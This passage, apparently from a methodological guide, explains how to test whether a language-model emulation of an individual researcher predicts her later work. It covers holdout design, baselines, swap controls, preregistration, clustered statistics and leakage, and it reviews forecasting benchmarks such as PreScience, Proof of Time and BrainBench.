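To reduce the effect of style, the tester can have a separate model paraphrase the forecast and the target paper before the judge sees them. The model rewrites each as a short list of plain claims, covering the question, the method, the conclusion and how confident the writer is, and replaces the researcher's own terms with ordinary descriptions. It should paraphrase the two texts separately, because a model that sees both might make them more alike. The baselines' forecasts need the same paraphrasing, or the judge may recognise the emulation's forecasts by their format.

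A careless paraphrase can drop a "not" or turn "probably" into "certainly", and ordinary words can lose distinctions that some of a researcher's terms express. Converting a forecast to another format before scoring can also damage it. In IdeaForecastBench, a program cut the method descriptions in the ideas from the team's trained system to a median of four words, and the team could not tell whether the low scores came from poor ideas or from the conversion.

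A tester can check the procedure by planting two predictions, one in the researcher's style with her conclusion reversed and one in a stranger's style with her actual conclusion. After paraphrasing, the judge should rate the second much higher. If it doesn't, the score still measures style.

### Separating the person from the field

Even a reliable score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the models received a research question taken from the target paper, along with earlier papers that had inspired it. Before any extra training, the largest model they used scored 62.6 with the question alone and 63.0 with the papers added, so nearly all of the score came from the question. Someone who saw only the 63.0 might think that the model had worked out the next step from the literature.

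The same could happen with a researcher's record, so the result to report is the person-specific gain, *G*:

*G* = score with the person's record − field-only score

The tester has to use the same judge and number of attempts for both forecasts. For bits per byte, where lower is better, the tester reverses the subtraction. A model that uses only information about the field will make equally good forecasts with and without the record, so its gain will be about zero even if both scores are high. With the credit rule above, the tester can get the gain in bits by replacing *q* with the field-only forecast's probability.

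A positive gain may still reflect only the knowledge of probes in the researcher's record. In the swap control, the tester checks for this by building a second emulation in the same way from a similar researcher's record and having it predict the first researcher's work. These invented results are for two researchers, Ana and Ben, who both study probes. Each answered 100 conditional questions.

| Forecast | Matches with Ana's answers | Matches with Ben's answers |
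|---|---|---|
| Field-only baseline | 35 | 33 |
| Emulation of Ana | 45 | 41 |
| Emulation of Ben | 43 | 44 |

Ana's emulation has a person-specific gain of 10 points, but Ben's emulation scores only 2 points lower when predicting her answers. The other 8 points therefore come from something that both records provide, probably knowledge of research on probes. If the emulations contained only knowledge of the field and its subfields, swapping them would make no difference.

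It helps to run the swap in both directions, because one emulation may simply be better than the other. If Ana writes more clearly than Ben, a model given her record might predict everyone's answers better. Averaging the two advantages removes such differences:

((45 − 43) + (44 − 41)) / 2 = 2.5 points

An advantage this small could be due to chance. Suppose that, on Ana's 100 questions, her emulation was right on 12 that Ben's missed, and Ben's was right on 10 that hers missed. The standard error of the 2-point difference is about √(12 + 10), or 4.7 points. The tester would need thousands of questions, or many pairs of researchers, to detect a real difference of this size.

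The choice of the second researcher affects the result. If Ben works on something unrelated, his emulation will do badly and Ana's will look more specific to her than it is. If Ben is her closest collaborator, they may agree on most questions, and the swap will show little difference even when both emulations are excellent. The tester can choose several researchers whose topics before the cutoff were close to Ana's, leave out her frequent coauthors, and use records of similar length. Questions that Ana and the others answered differently are the most informative, since an emulation that has learned only their shared views cannot predict which answer is hers.

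## A worked test of one researcher

This example again uses Ana, the alignment researcher who studies probes. The case and all its results are invented, but a small team could run such a test today. The cutoff date is the end of 2023, and the holdout period is 2024 and 2025. In that period Ana led five projects, each producing one paper and three posts, so there are 20 targets.

As controls, the team chooses nine other researchers who wrote about similar topics before 2024 and have never been Ana's coauthors. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which matches authors to papers withheld from their records, also removes coauthors and duplicate targets from its pool of wrong options.

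The team then runs the test in four steps:

1. Build ten emulations in the same way from Llama 3.1, each with one person's record, and cut the records to the same length.
2. For each target, give all ten emulations the question Ana took up and the facts she was working from. Each writes one short conclusion.
3. Paraphrase the ten predictions and Ana's real conclusion, and have an LLM judge pick the prediction closest to hers. If it came from Ana's emulation, that emulation wins the target.
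4. Have the judge also mark whether each prediction matches Ana's conclusion, and do the same for a field-only baseline.

An emulation that had learned nothing particular to Ana would win about 10 percent of the targets.

### Fixing the rules in advance

A team that makes its choices after seeing the scores can pick from a wide range of results. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, studied this problem in psychology, where some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. He repeated part of a well-known study with 66 defensible set-ups, varying the model, its randomness, the prompt and the background information. In the 53 that gave usable results, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

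Under the pass rule below, an emulation no better than chance would pass about 4 percent of the time. If a team tried 20 such set-ups with independent results, the probability that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent.

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means posting a time-stamped plan before seeing the outcomes. Ana's team would write down the following:

| Decision | Choice in Ana's test |
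|---|---|
| Layers to predict | Interpretation, and judgement of other people's work |
| Targets | Every paper or post of over 300 words from the projects she led |
| Forecasts allowed | One per emulation per target, with no second draws |
| Judge | A named model version with fixed instructions, checked by two colleagues on 50 predictions |
| Baselines | Nine control emulations and a field-only forecast |
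| Leakage checks | Dates and unpredictable details, for all 20 targets |
| Exclusion rule | Drop a target if its content predates the cutoff or an emulation gives two details it could not have predicted |
| Pass | At least 7 wins out of 20; after exclusions, a 95 percent interval, adjusted for related targets, that lies above 10 percent |

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose that modellers fill in two forms. They complete the first before any training, to define the problem, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They complete the second after the model is final but before testing it, to record how they built it, whether anyone has already looked at the test data, and what has changed since the original plan.

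The test data, Ana's 2024 papers, have been public for years, so members of the team may have read them. The team can have someone who hasn't read them build the emulations. That person can choose the settings by using her work up to 2021 to predict her work from 2022 and 2023. Llama 3.1 was probably trained on the 2022 and 2023 work, so this may favour whichever settings best help the model reproduce what it memorised.

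A plan also has to be followed when the result is disappointing, and *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* counts reporting all the planned analyses as part of preregistration. Hofman and colleagues tried their forms with six doctoral students, who built models to predict depression in teenagers. When asked what they would do about a low test score, three of the students described steps that involved going back to the test data.

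Without preregistration, outsiders would have to trust that the team accounted for everything it tried. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that statistical inference can be valid without preregistration, and that may be true for a team that does account for everything.

### What 20 targets can show

Suppose that Ana's emulation wins 8 of the 20 targets, or 40 percent. The common formula for a 95 percent interval relies on large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 questions its intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, and that they did worse with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a share *p* of *n* independent targets, and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

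[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 8 of 20 it runs from about 22 to 61 percent, well above the 10 percent expected by chance.

However, Ana's targets are not independent. If her emulation understands why she distrusts quiz questions, it may win all four targets from that project, and otherwise it may lose all four. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it for groups of *m* items whose results have a correlation of *ρ* within each group:

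design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

With four targets per project and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The 20 targets carry as much information as 20 / 2.5 = 8 independent ones. With *n* = 8, the Wilson interval widens to 15–71 percent.

The interval is still above 10 percent, so Ana's emulation passes. The pass mark is 7 of 20 because that is the lowest score whose adjusted interval is entirely above 10 percent. Without the adjustment for clustering, the mark would be 5.

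Passing is fairly good evidence, but failing is weak evidence, because an emulation with a true win rate of 40 percent would still get fewer than 7 wins about 35 percent of the time if the results cluster as assumed.

Adding targets from the same projects would hardly help. With ten targets from each of the five projects, the design effect is 5.5, so the 50 targets count as only 9 independent ones. At this correlation, five projects can never provide the equivalent of more than ten independent targets. Twenty comments on 20 unrelated papers could count as the full 20, so the team should look for targets from unrelated work before adding more from the same projects.

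Adding judges doesn't make up for having few questions either. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment with GPT-3, trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Twenty-five experts on Dennett tried to pick his real answer out of five and succeeded 51 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. More experts would give a steadier average, but the experiment would still cover only ten questions.

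The correlation of 0.5 is a guess. In education research most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, though a researcher's project may be more uniform than a class of students. The targets would be equivalent to 12.5 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2 and to five at 1. Even at 1, the interval for 8 of 20 would run from 12 to 77 percent, so this pass doesn't depend on the guess.

A team can instead estimate the effect of clustering from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how. On one reading test it examined, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. But this method needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50, and Ana has only five projects. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters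 explicitly gave intervals with the right coverage. A team able to fit such a model should preregister it and use the design effect for planning.

### When three successes turn out to be leaks

Suppose the leakage checks flag three targets, all among the eight wins. In each, Ana's emulation named a dataset and an accuracy figure that nobody could have known in 2023. The exclusion rule removes all three, which leaves 5 wins out of 17, or 29 percent.

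The ordinary Wilson interval for 5 wins on 17 targets is 13 to 53 percent, so a team that ignored clustering would still announce a pass. The projects now contain 3.4 targets on average, which gives a design effect of 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.2, so the 17 targets are equivalent to about 7.7 independent ones. The adjusted interval is 9 to 63 percent. It includes 10 percent, so the emulation, which needed 6 wins to pass, fails.

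The best estimate is still nearly three times the chance rate, so it is fair to call this result inconclusive. A single target can change the conclusion of a test this small, so the plan has to include the exclusion rule. If the team had instead found reasons to drop three of the losses, the score would have risen to 8 of 17, or 47 percent. Whoever applies the rule should check every target without knowing which ones the emulation won.

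Leakage can affect a contest between ten emulations even though all of them are built from the same model, whose training data could have included Ana's later papers. Ana's record may prompt the model to recall her paper when the other nine records do not, so a leak can look just like knowledge of the person.

### Reading the scores together

The number of wins shows whether Ana's record beats other people's. To find out what the emulation is good for, the team also needs the match rates and Ana's agreement with herself on repeated questions. Four combinations call for different conclusions:

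| Combination | Emulation matches Ana | Field-only baseline matches Ana | Ana matches herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, high gain | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| High score, no gain | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Low score, good ceiling | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| Low score, poor ceiling | 25% | 20% | 30% |

The emulation has both the high score and the high person-specific gain that the team hopes for. It reaches four-fifths of Ana's self-agreement rate, and her record accounts for half of its score. But with only 20 targets, the gain is very uncertain. Suppose the emulation was right and the baseline wrong on seven targets, and the reverse was true on one. The standard error of the 30-point difference is then about 12 points. Allowing for clustering raises it to about 20, which gives a rough 95 percent interval of −9 to 69 points. The team should report the gain as promising and collect more targets.

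If the score is high but the gain is zero, most informed colleagues may share Ana's conclusions, or the questions may have revealed the answers. The emulation might still be useful, but a general model with no record of Ana would be just as useful and easier to build. In a real case of this, Cummins compared 252 set-ups with human survey data and found that the best one gave the model no information about the individual respondents.

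A low score with a good ceiling counts against the emulation, because Ana's answers were consistent enough to predict and the emulation failed to predict them. The cause could be a weak underlying model, a record with too little of her reasoning in it, or the chatbot training that Gwern complains about. The team can try to fix these problems, but it then needs new targets for the next test because it has learned from the old ones.

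When both the score and the ceiling are low, the test provides little evidence about the emulation. A match rate of 25 percent is most of what Ana herself achieves. The team has chosen questions on which her views are unsettled, and it should run the test again with different questions.

### Testing many researchers

The team can learn much more from its ten emulations by treating each of the ten researchers as the target in turn. If the others also have 20 targets in five projects, there are 200 targets in 50 projects, equivalent to about 80 independent targets. An average win rate of 25 percent would then have an interval of roughly 17 to 35 percent, clearly above chance, whereas the same rate for Ana alone, 5 of 20, would fail the test. Rotating the targets also cancels out differences in the emulations' general quality, as running the swap control in both directions does.

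Estimating the gain takes more data still. Miller's formula gives the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference *δ* with 80 percent probability:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / *δ*²

Suppose the gain is 10 points and exactly one of the two forecasts is right on 30 percent of the questions. The variance is then 0.29 and *n* is about 230. If the targets are grouped into projects of four, *n* rises to about 570, which would take 29 researchers with as many targets as Ana.

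In *MUSES*, the benchmark on finding the sources of a researcher's next paper, ranking quality over 130,171 cases was 6.3 to 6.9 times as high with the researcher's own publications as with those of three similar researchers. Chance can't explain a difference that large in a sample of that size, but choosing references is very different from reaching conclusions.

An average can hide large differences between emulations. An average rate of 25 percent could mean that all ten emulations win a quarter of their targets, or that three win 60 percent and seven do no better than chance. Someone who wants to consult Ana's emulation needs to know which group it belongs to, which the average doesn't show.

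The group can still improve the estimate for Ana. Suppose a test of 50 researchers finds an average win rate of 25 percent, and that true rates differ between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ana's own score of 40 percent has a standard error of about 17 points. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives her score a weight of

10² / (10² + 17²) ≈ 0.25

and the combined estimate is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 25, or about 29 percent. Three-quarters of that figure's weight comes from other people, so it is only as good as the assumption that Ana resembles them.

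### Judging another team's claim

Someone reading a report that an emulation has passed a temporal holdout test can ask:

- Does the plan have a time stamp from before the scoring, and does the report include every analysis in it?
- How many models, prompts and settings did the team try, and did it choose between them on the targets?
- What evidence is there for the model's cutoff date, apart from the developer's statement?
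- Did the team check the failures for leakage as well as the successes, and would the result survive the loss of its three most doubtful successes?
- How close are the control researchers' topics to hers?
- Did the field-only baseline use the same model, questions and number of attempts?
- How many separate projects do the targets come from? If the report ignores clustering, a reader can recalculate the interval with a correlation of 0.5.
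- Did people check the judge's decisions, and did the team remove the researcher's style first?
- How often does the researcher agree with herself?
- Does the claim concern this researcher, or an average over many?
- Which layer did the emulation predict? A pass on topics is no evidence about judgement.

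## What tests using authors' records have found

Researchers have tried parts of this test on thousands of authors. The broadest attempt is *PreScience*, the benchmark that introduced the LACER scale. Its targets are about 98,000 AI papers posted to arXiv between October 2023 and September 2025. Forecasting methods can learn from the first year's papers and are tested on the second year's. About 400,000 other papers provide the history, including the authors' earlier work and the papers they built on.

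| Task | What the method receives | What it predicts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The earlier papers that most influenced the target paper | Title and abstract | 5.86 out of 10 |
| Prior work | The authors | Those influential papers | 0.15 out of 1 |
| Collaborators | The first author | The other authors | 0.49 out of 1 |
| Future combinations | The target paper | Earlier papers that later work will build on together with it | 0.38 out of 1 |
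| Citations | The target paper, its authors and references | Citations in the first year | Correlation of 0.44 |
| Topic trends | The first year's papers | Change in each topic's share of papers | 17% of variation explained |
| Topic-pair trends | The first year's papers | The same for pairs of topics | 19% of variation explained |

The scores out of 1 come from a ranking measure called nDCG. A correct answer counts for more the nearer it is to the top of the list, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

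### Writing an abstract from the paper's references

In the contribution task, a language model reads the titles and abstracts of a paper's influential references, about three on average, and predicts the paper's title and abstract. A judge rates the prediction against the real abstract on the LACER scale. The team also tested GPT-5 with more material.

| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| One of the references, returned unchanged | 4.31 |
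| GPT-5 with the references | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with the references and related papers | 5.59 |
| GPT-5 with the references and the authors' earlier papers | 5.72 |
| GPT-5 as an agent that can search the full earlier record | 5.86 |

Adding the authors' earlier papers raised the score by 0.08, which directly measures how much a record improves a forecast of a paper's content. The gain is small but probably real. Each average has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.06, but the comparison should be more precise than those intervals suggest because it uses the same papers with and without the record. Adding related papers did not help, so extra text alone does not explain the gain.

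According to the main text, this comparison used the full test set of about 5,000 papers, but according to an appendix, it used 500. The reported intervals fit the larger number. With 500 papers, they would be about three times as wide, and a gain of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5 also received only a small part of each author's record, at most three recent papers per author and 15 per team, so the result is weak evidence about an emulation built from hundreds of essays by one person. The agent scored higher, but access to more of the authors' papers was only one of its advantages. It could also search everyone else's papers, and it cost about three times as much to run.

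All five forecasts, including the returned reference, depend on information nobody had at the cutoff. The influential references come from the finished target paper, so they reveal part of what the authors decided to write. If a tester told the emulation that Ana's next paper builds on a method for training probes, a set of quiz questions and a study of lies in long tasks, the emulation could work out her topic and most of her method. This would count as leakage in an open prediction, though a conditional prediction can allow it.

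*PreScience* also tests how much the score depends on which references the model is given. On 984 papers, GPT-5 scored 4.74 with about three references chosen at random from the target paper's list, 5.62 with the three or so most influential ones, and 6.89 with all of them (about 35). Providing the full list instead of about three random references therefore raised the score by 2.15 points, while adding the authors' papers changed it by 0.08.

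Not all later information helped. When the team told GPT-5 how many citations the target paper would receive in its first year, its average score fell from 5.64 to 5.37. Scores also hardly varied with a paper's later citations, so by this measure papers that became influential were no harder to forecast than the rest.

### Predicting references, collaborators and reception

The prior-work task removes the hint and gives the method only the team's names and history. The method has to rank all earlier papers by how likely the team is to build on them. The best nDCG was 0.15. For a paper with one influential reference, a method would earn that score by ranking the reference about 101st. This is far better than chance in a collection of several hundred thousand papers, but someone who read the top of the list would seldom learn what the team was about to do. Counting only as many top guesses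 as there were real references, 6 or 7 percent of the guesses were correct.

Counting how often the authors had previously cited each paper scored 0.10, two-thirds of the best result. This count worked best for papers the team already used. Embedding methods did poorly on all papers, and worse on unfamiliar ones. A change of direction would often appear first in citations to unfamiliar papers, so these methods are weakest on the papers for which a forecast would be most informative.

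Predicting collaborators also depends on repetition. The best simple method, which ranks past coauthors by how often they have written with the researcher, scored 0.40, compared with 0.28 for the best embedding method. To improve on this, the team had Claude Opus 4.7 spend 12 hours designing and testing ranking programs. Its best program scored 0.49, but it still started from coauthorship counts, which it extended to coauthors of coauthors.

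The baselines almost never identified people who had not worked with the first author before. The baselines' rankings also got worse as the first author's publication history grew, because there were more past collaborators to choose among.

A tester should therefore report separate scores for work that continues an earlier project and work that starts something new. Otherwise an emulation of Ana could score well by predicting that she will keep using the same sources and working with the same people, which a tester could also predict by counting her past sources and collaborators.

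An author's record can also predict how readers will receive a paper, without predicting its content. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks new preprints by topic and by their authors' reputations. In a sealed test on 10,386 papers from September and October 2026, papers with an author the tool had matched to a ranked researcher were twice as likely to reach the top tenth for early citations. Weighting by reputation improved the top tenth of the monthly rankings by 3.8 points over topic alone in May to August, but by only 1.1 points in September and October.

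Chen and colleagues also found that they had assigned 46 percent of the credit in their library by name alone, before they began requiring an affiliation or a shared coauthor as evidence of identity. Some records in a large benchmark may therefore mix the work of several people with the same name, which would hide any benefit from modelling one of them.

### Whether the models had read the papers

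GPT-5's stated cutoff is 30 September 2024, the day before the test year begins. Going by that date, all the papers in its test appeared after its training data ended, though with no margin for error. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have cutoffs within the test year. For these three, *PreScience* compared average scores on papers from the month before each model's cutoff with those from the month after.

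| Model | Month before cutoff | Month after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 5.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.05 | 5.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.71 | 5.60 |

If the models had memorised the earlier papers, their scores should drop after the cutoff. One model's score rose and two fell slightly, so the team concludes that any effect of memorisation is small compared with the differences between models.

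However, the check could easily miss leakage. Papers from the last month covered by the training data are discussed least in that data, because people had little time to write about them. The stated cutoff can also be a few months too early, in which case both months would fall within the training data. This evidence is too weak to support the claim of "no risk of contamination" in the announcement of *PreScience*.

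### A simulated year of research

The team also combined three of the tasks to simulate AI research from October 2024 onward. For each simulated paper, the program takes these steps:

1. Choose a first author at random and predict the collaborators.
2. Predict which earlier papers the team will build on.
3. Have GPT-5 write a title and abstract from those papers.
4. Add the result to the literature, where later simulated papers can build on it.

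The simulation produced about 250 papers a day for 365 days, and the team ran it six times. To measure diversity, they took 100 papers from each month and rated how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours. The simulated papers resembled one another more than the real papers of the same months did.

The simulated papers also became less novel as the year went on. This decline largely disappeared when the team compared them only with the real literature from before the simulation began. GPT-5 was therefore repeating ideas from earlier simulated papers rather than returning to old ones.

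The predicted teams and references were more varied than the real ones, so the loss of diversity probably happened when GPT-5 wrote the abstracts. Emulations of different researchers might converge in the same way if they are all built on one model. The simulation does not show whether they would, because GPT-5 received the predicted references but no researcher's record. Ana's team could test this by asking the ten researchers and their ten emulations the same questions, then checking whether the emulations disagree with one another as often as the researchers do.

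### Matching professors to their later papers

*Proof of Time* comes closer to testing knowledge of particular people. Its evidence is what a set of professors published from 2021 to 2024, and its targets are their papers from 2025. There are three tasks:

- Predict a professor's main field in 2025 (73 questions).
- Match professors to 2025 papers from which the team has removed the authors' names, with "None" as one of the options (76 questions).
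- Classify the field of a set of recent papers (9 questions).

Eleven models answered with and without tools. With tools, a model could search the professors' earlier papers and run its own analyses, but it had no internet access. Average accuracy on the three tasks was near zero without tools and about two-thirds with them. The team's *Proof of Time* summary puts the gain at roughly 60 points and describes the project as late-stage work in progress.

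Most of this gain may come from the records and not from the tools, because the models without tools also had no access to the professors' papers. A fairer comparison would include the relevant papers in the prompt of a model without tools. The near-zero score on the matching task is also strange, because random guessing among its five options would be right 20 percent of the time. The models without records may often have chosen "None" or failed to give a valid answer.

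The field questions are probably easy for a model with the records, because the files it can search include an area label for each professor. Another language model assigned these labels from the earlier papers. Most researchers stay in the same broad field, so a program that copied the old label might do well, and it would be the natural baseline.

The small samples make the accuracy estimates imprecise. With 76 questions, an accuracy of two-thirds has a standard error of about 5 points. With nine questions, six correct answers would give a 95 percent interval from 35 to 88 percent. Testing eleven models on the same nine questions does not make the sample larger.

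Accuracy also depended heavily on how long a model could work. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the whole benchmark, which includes tasks unrelated to professors, rose from 17 percent with a limit of 15 messages to 41 percent with a limit of 50. An LLM judge that read the agents' logs noted luck or guessing in 43 percent of the runs that ended in a correct answer. An emulation and the baseline it is compared with therefore need the same limit, and a correct answer is not proof of sound reasoning.

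The split by date is mostly sound, but Claude Opus 4.5 may have read some of the papers it had to match. *PreScience* gives that model's training cutoff as 31 May 2025, but the team set its test cutoff at January 2025. The team used the same test cutoff for every other model except GPT-5.2, which has a test cutoff of September 2025 because its training cutoff is later.

*Proof of Time* looked for memorisation by asking eleven models to predict which of four award levels papers had received at language-processing conferences. It compared their accuracy on 197 papers from before 2025 and 122 from 2025. Memorisation should have made the older papers easier, but seven models did better on the newer ones, three did worse and one got none right in either group. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 3.5 percent on the older papers to 28.7 percent on the newer ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 47.2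 to 29.5 percent.

Random guessing would average 25 percent, so most of the scores on older papers were no better than guessing. The two groups may also differ in difficulty or in their mix of awards. The comparison doesn't establish whether the models remembered the awards.

### Why recognising a paper is easier than predicting it

A model can recognise an author's paper from a single feature that separates it from the alternatives. If Ana's 2025 abstract appears beside four from other subfields, the word "probe" may be enough. The abstract already states that she tried probes on long tasks and blamed the quiz format when they failed, so the model only has to judge whether those ideas suit her, not predict them.

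The difference in difficulty can be measured in bits. Choosing correctly among five equally likely options takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Picking the correct paper out of 465,000, roughly the number in the collection behind the *PreScience* test set, takes about 18.8 bits. Writing the right abstract with no options to choose from takes even more.

A model may be able to identify an author without being given that person's record. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives a single text, names the human author, and quotes the passages that point to that person. Any other information the model uses about the author has to come from its training. In Ana's test, a question that quotes her might therefore let the field-only baseline model identify her, even if her name is left out, and use information about her views from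 its training. Rewriting the questions in neutral language would reduce this risk.

### Models of one scholar

*MirrorMind* (2025) introduces Sci-Twin, a benchmark for models of individual scientists. It covers 200 authors from many fields, each with 30 to 60 publications. Given an author's recent papers, the model picks which of ten candidate papers the author wrote next. The candidates appear as summaries written by a language model instead of the original abstracts, which removes much of the author's style.

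Choosing the next paper is still a recognition task. For it to be a temporal holdout test, the author's papers must be in date order and the model's training must have ended before the next paper appeared. If training ended later, the model may choose correctly because its training data showed who wrote the paper. Other Sci-Twin questions ask whether the author has worked on a given concept. These test knowledge of the record, so a tester should score them separately from the choice of the next paper.

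The GPT-3 experiment, in which experts tried to pick Daniel Dennett's real answer from among four generated by the model, did not test predictions of his later work. According to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), readers of philosophy blogs picked the real answer 48 percent of the time, almost as often as the experts. Participants without this background did not do significantly better than guessing.

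The model does well in this experiment when people mistake its answers for Dennett's, even if Dennett would have rejected them. Its four answers to one question could contradict one another and still all seem plausible. A holdout test would instead compare each answer with what Dennett later argued.

### Digital twins of survey participants

In survey research, a digital twin is a model that answers questions as a particular participant would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) builds twins by giving six language models a text description of each participant. The twins are tested on predicting participants' answers in the fourth wave of a survey, which repeated 17 tasks from the first three. Sixteen of the tasks are classic experiments on biases in judgement, and one is about prices.

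Repeating the tasks shows how often people give the same answer again, which gives the kind of ceiling that Ana's test needs. It also makes the test easier than predicting a researcher's later work, because the fourth-wave questions are the same as the first ones, and a twin with access to the participant's earlier answers could copy them.

The study measures two correlations that are easy to confuse. Item-level correlation measures whether the participants who gave higher answers to a given question have twins who also gave higher answers to it. Participant-profile correlation measures whether one person's answers are high and low on the same questions as their twin's.

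A twin can have a high profile correlation even if its ratings reflect nothing specific to the individual. Suppose most people rate three products at 6, 4 and 2 out of 7, and one participant rates them at 7, 5 and 1. A twin that always gives the typical ratings puts the products in the same order as this participant, so its profile correlation is 1. But if every participant's twin gives those same ratings, the twins' ratings don't vary on any question, so no item-level correlation can be calculated.

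An emulation of a researcher may approve and disapprove of the same papers as she does only because most of her field shares those opinions. The tester therefore also has to take one paper at a time and check whether emulations of its critics criticise it while emulations of its supporters defend it.

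## Predicting results and discoveries rather than topics

A faithful emulation should repeat a researcher's wrong guesses about experiments, so a correct prediction can be a bad sign. Suppose Ana expected her probe to be about 85 percent accurate on long tasks, but it was only 60 percent accurate. If an emulation of her predicts 60 percent, the prediction reflects either a better understanding of neural networks than she had or information from her later paper.

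A model that is right about the world can't fully agree with a person who makes mistakes. Suppose Ana guesses the outcomes of ten yes-or-no experiments and gets six right, while a model gets nine right. They must disagree on at least three. If the model is right on a share *a* of the questions and the person on a share *h*, then

agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *h*|

Scoring an emulation against the outcomes instead of Ana's guesses would therefore reward it for being a better scientist than she is.

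Making a discovery takes several abilities. In 1887, Michelson and Morley split a beam of light to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found no convincing sign of that motion. Someone with a description of the apparatus could have predicted this outcome. Choosing to run the experiment took a different ability. Einstein had to form a new concept to replace the ether with a new account of space and time in 1905. Most existing tests measure only the ability to predict outcomes.

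### Experiments described in advance

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. The team took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a different result. Neuroscientists had to pick the original. For language models, the team counted the version whose text the model predicted better as its choice. The models averaged 81.4 percent correct, and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 percent. The human figure rose to 66.2 percent when the team counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item.

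Authors already know the result when they write the opening sentences of an abstract, so those sentences may hint at it. The models did much worse when they were given only the passages that differed between the two versions of each abstract. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models combined the background and methods to work out the result, but a model that picked up hints from the framing would show the same drop. The team found no sign of memorisation. However, for models with public training data, their measure hardly distinguished text in that data from text outside it.

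For emulation, the more important finding is that people and models struggled with different items. Item difficulty had an average correlation of 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. Given their average scores, a model and an expert could agree on at most 82 percent of items. They would agree on about 58 percent if their errors were unrelated, and the low correlation suggests that the true figure is closer to 58 than to 82. In later work, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so a model can evidently predict results without reading as a person does.

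*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions, written by specialists, about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks for the outcome. Models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and a separate group of experts scored about 20 percent. But the experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they rated least predictable without running the experiment to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20 percent regardless of their ratings.

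In BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more accurate when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the difference in surprise between the two abstracts, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence, which may partly explain why the results differ. People also want an emulation to judge which experiments are worth running. A tester can check this by asking Ana and her emulation which experiments' outcomes they could predict without running them, and comparing their lists.

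### Which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can predict which of two AI research ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods, does better on most of a set of benchmarks. The test has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. Untuned models scored around 50 percent at best. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and combined with a tool for retrieving earlier papers scored 77 percent.

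Twenty-five researchers who study language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five people for each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent, and the system was right on 29, or 64.4 percent. If only the best researcher on each topic is counted, chosen by their score on these same pairs, the researchers were right on 27. Wen and colleagues say the system beat the experts "by a large margin", but the 16-point difference has a standard error of roughly 10 points. On 35 unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, the system's accuracy was 63.6 percent, which is encouraging but imprecise.

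Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, reversing the order of the ideas the second time, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 percent, so an untuned model that scores 50 percent may have some skill.

GPT-4.1 was 48 percent accurate when fine-tuned on its own written reasoning and 77 percent accurate when fine-tuned on the outcomes alone. The most accurate version therefore gives no argument for a tester to compare with a researcher's, and it may predict the winner for reasons Ana would reject.

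*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used the same strict scoring on a larger set of 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, scored 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. However, the team split the ideas into training and test sets within each period, so Qwen3-8B had trained on ideas from the same years as the test ideas.

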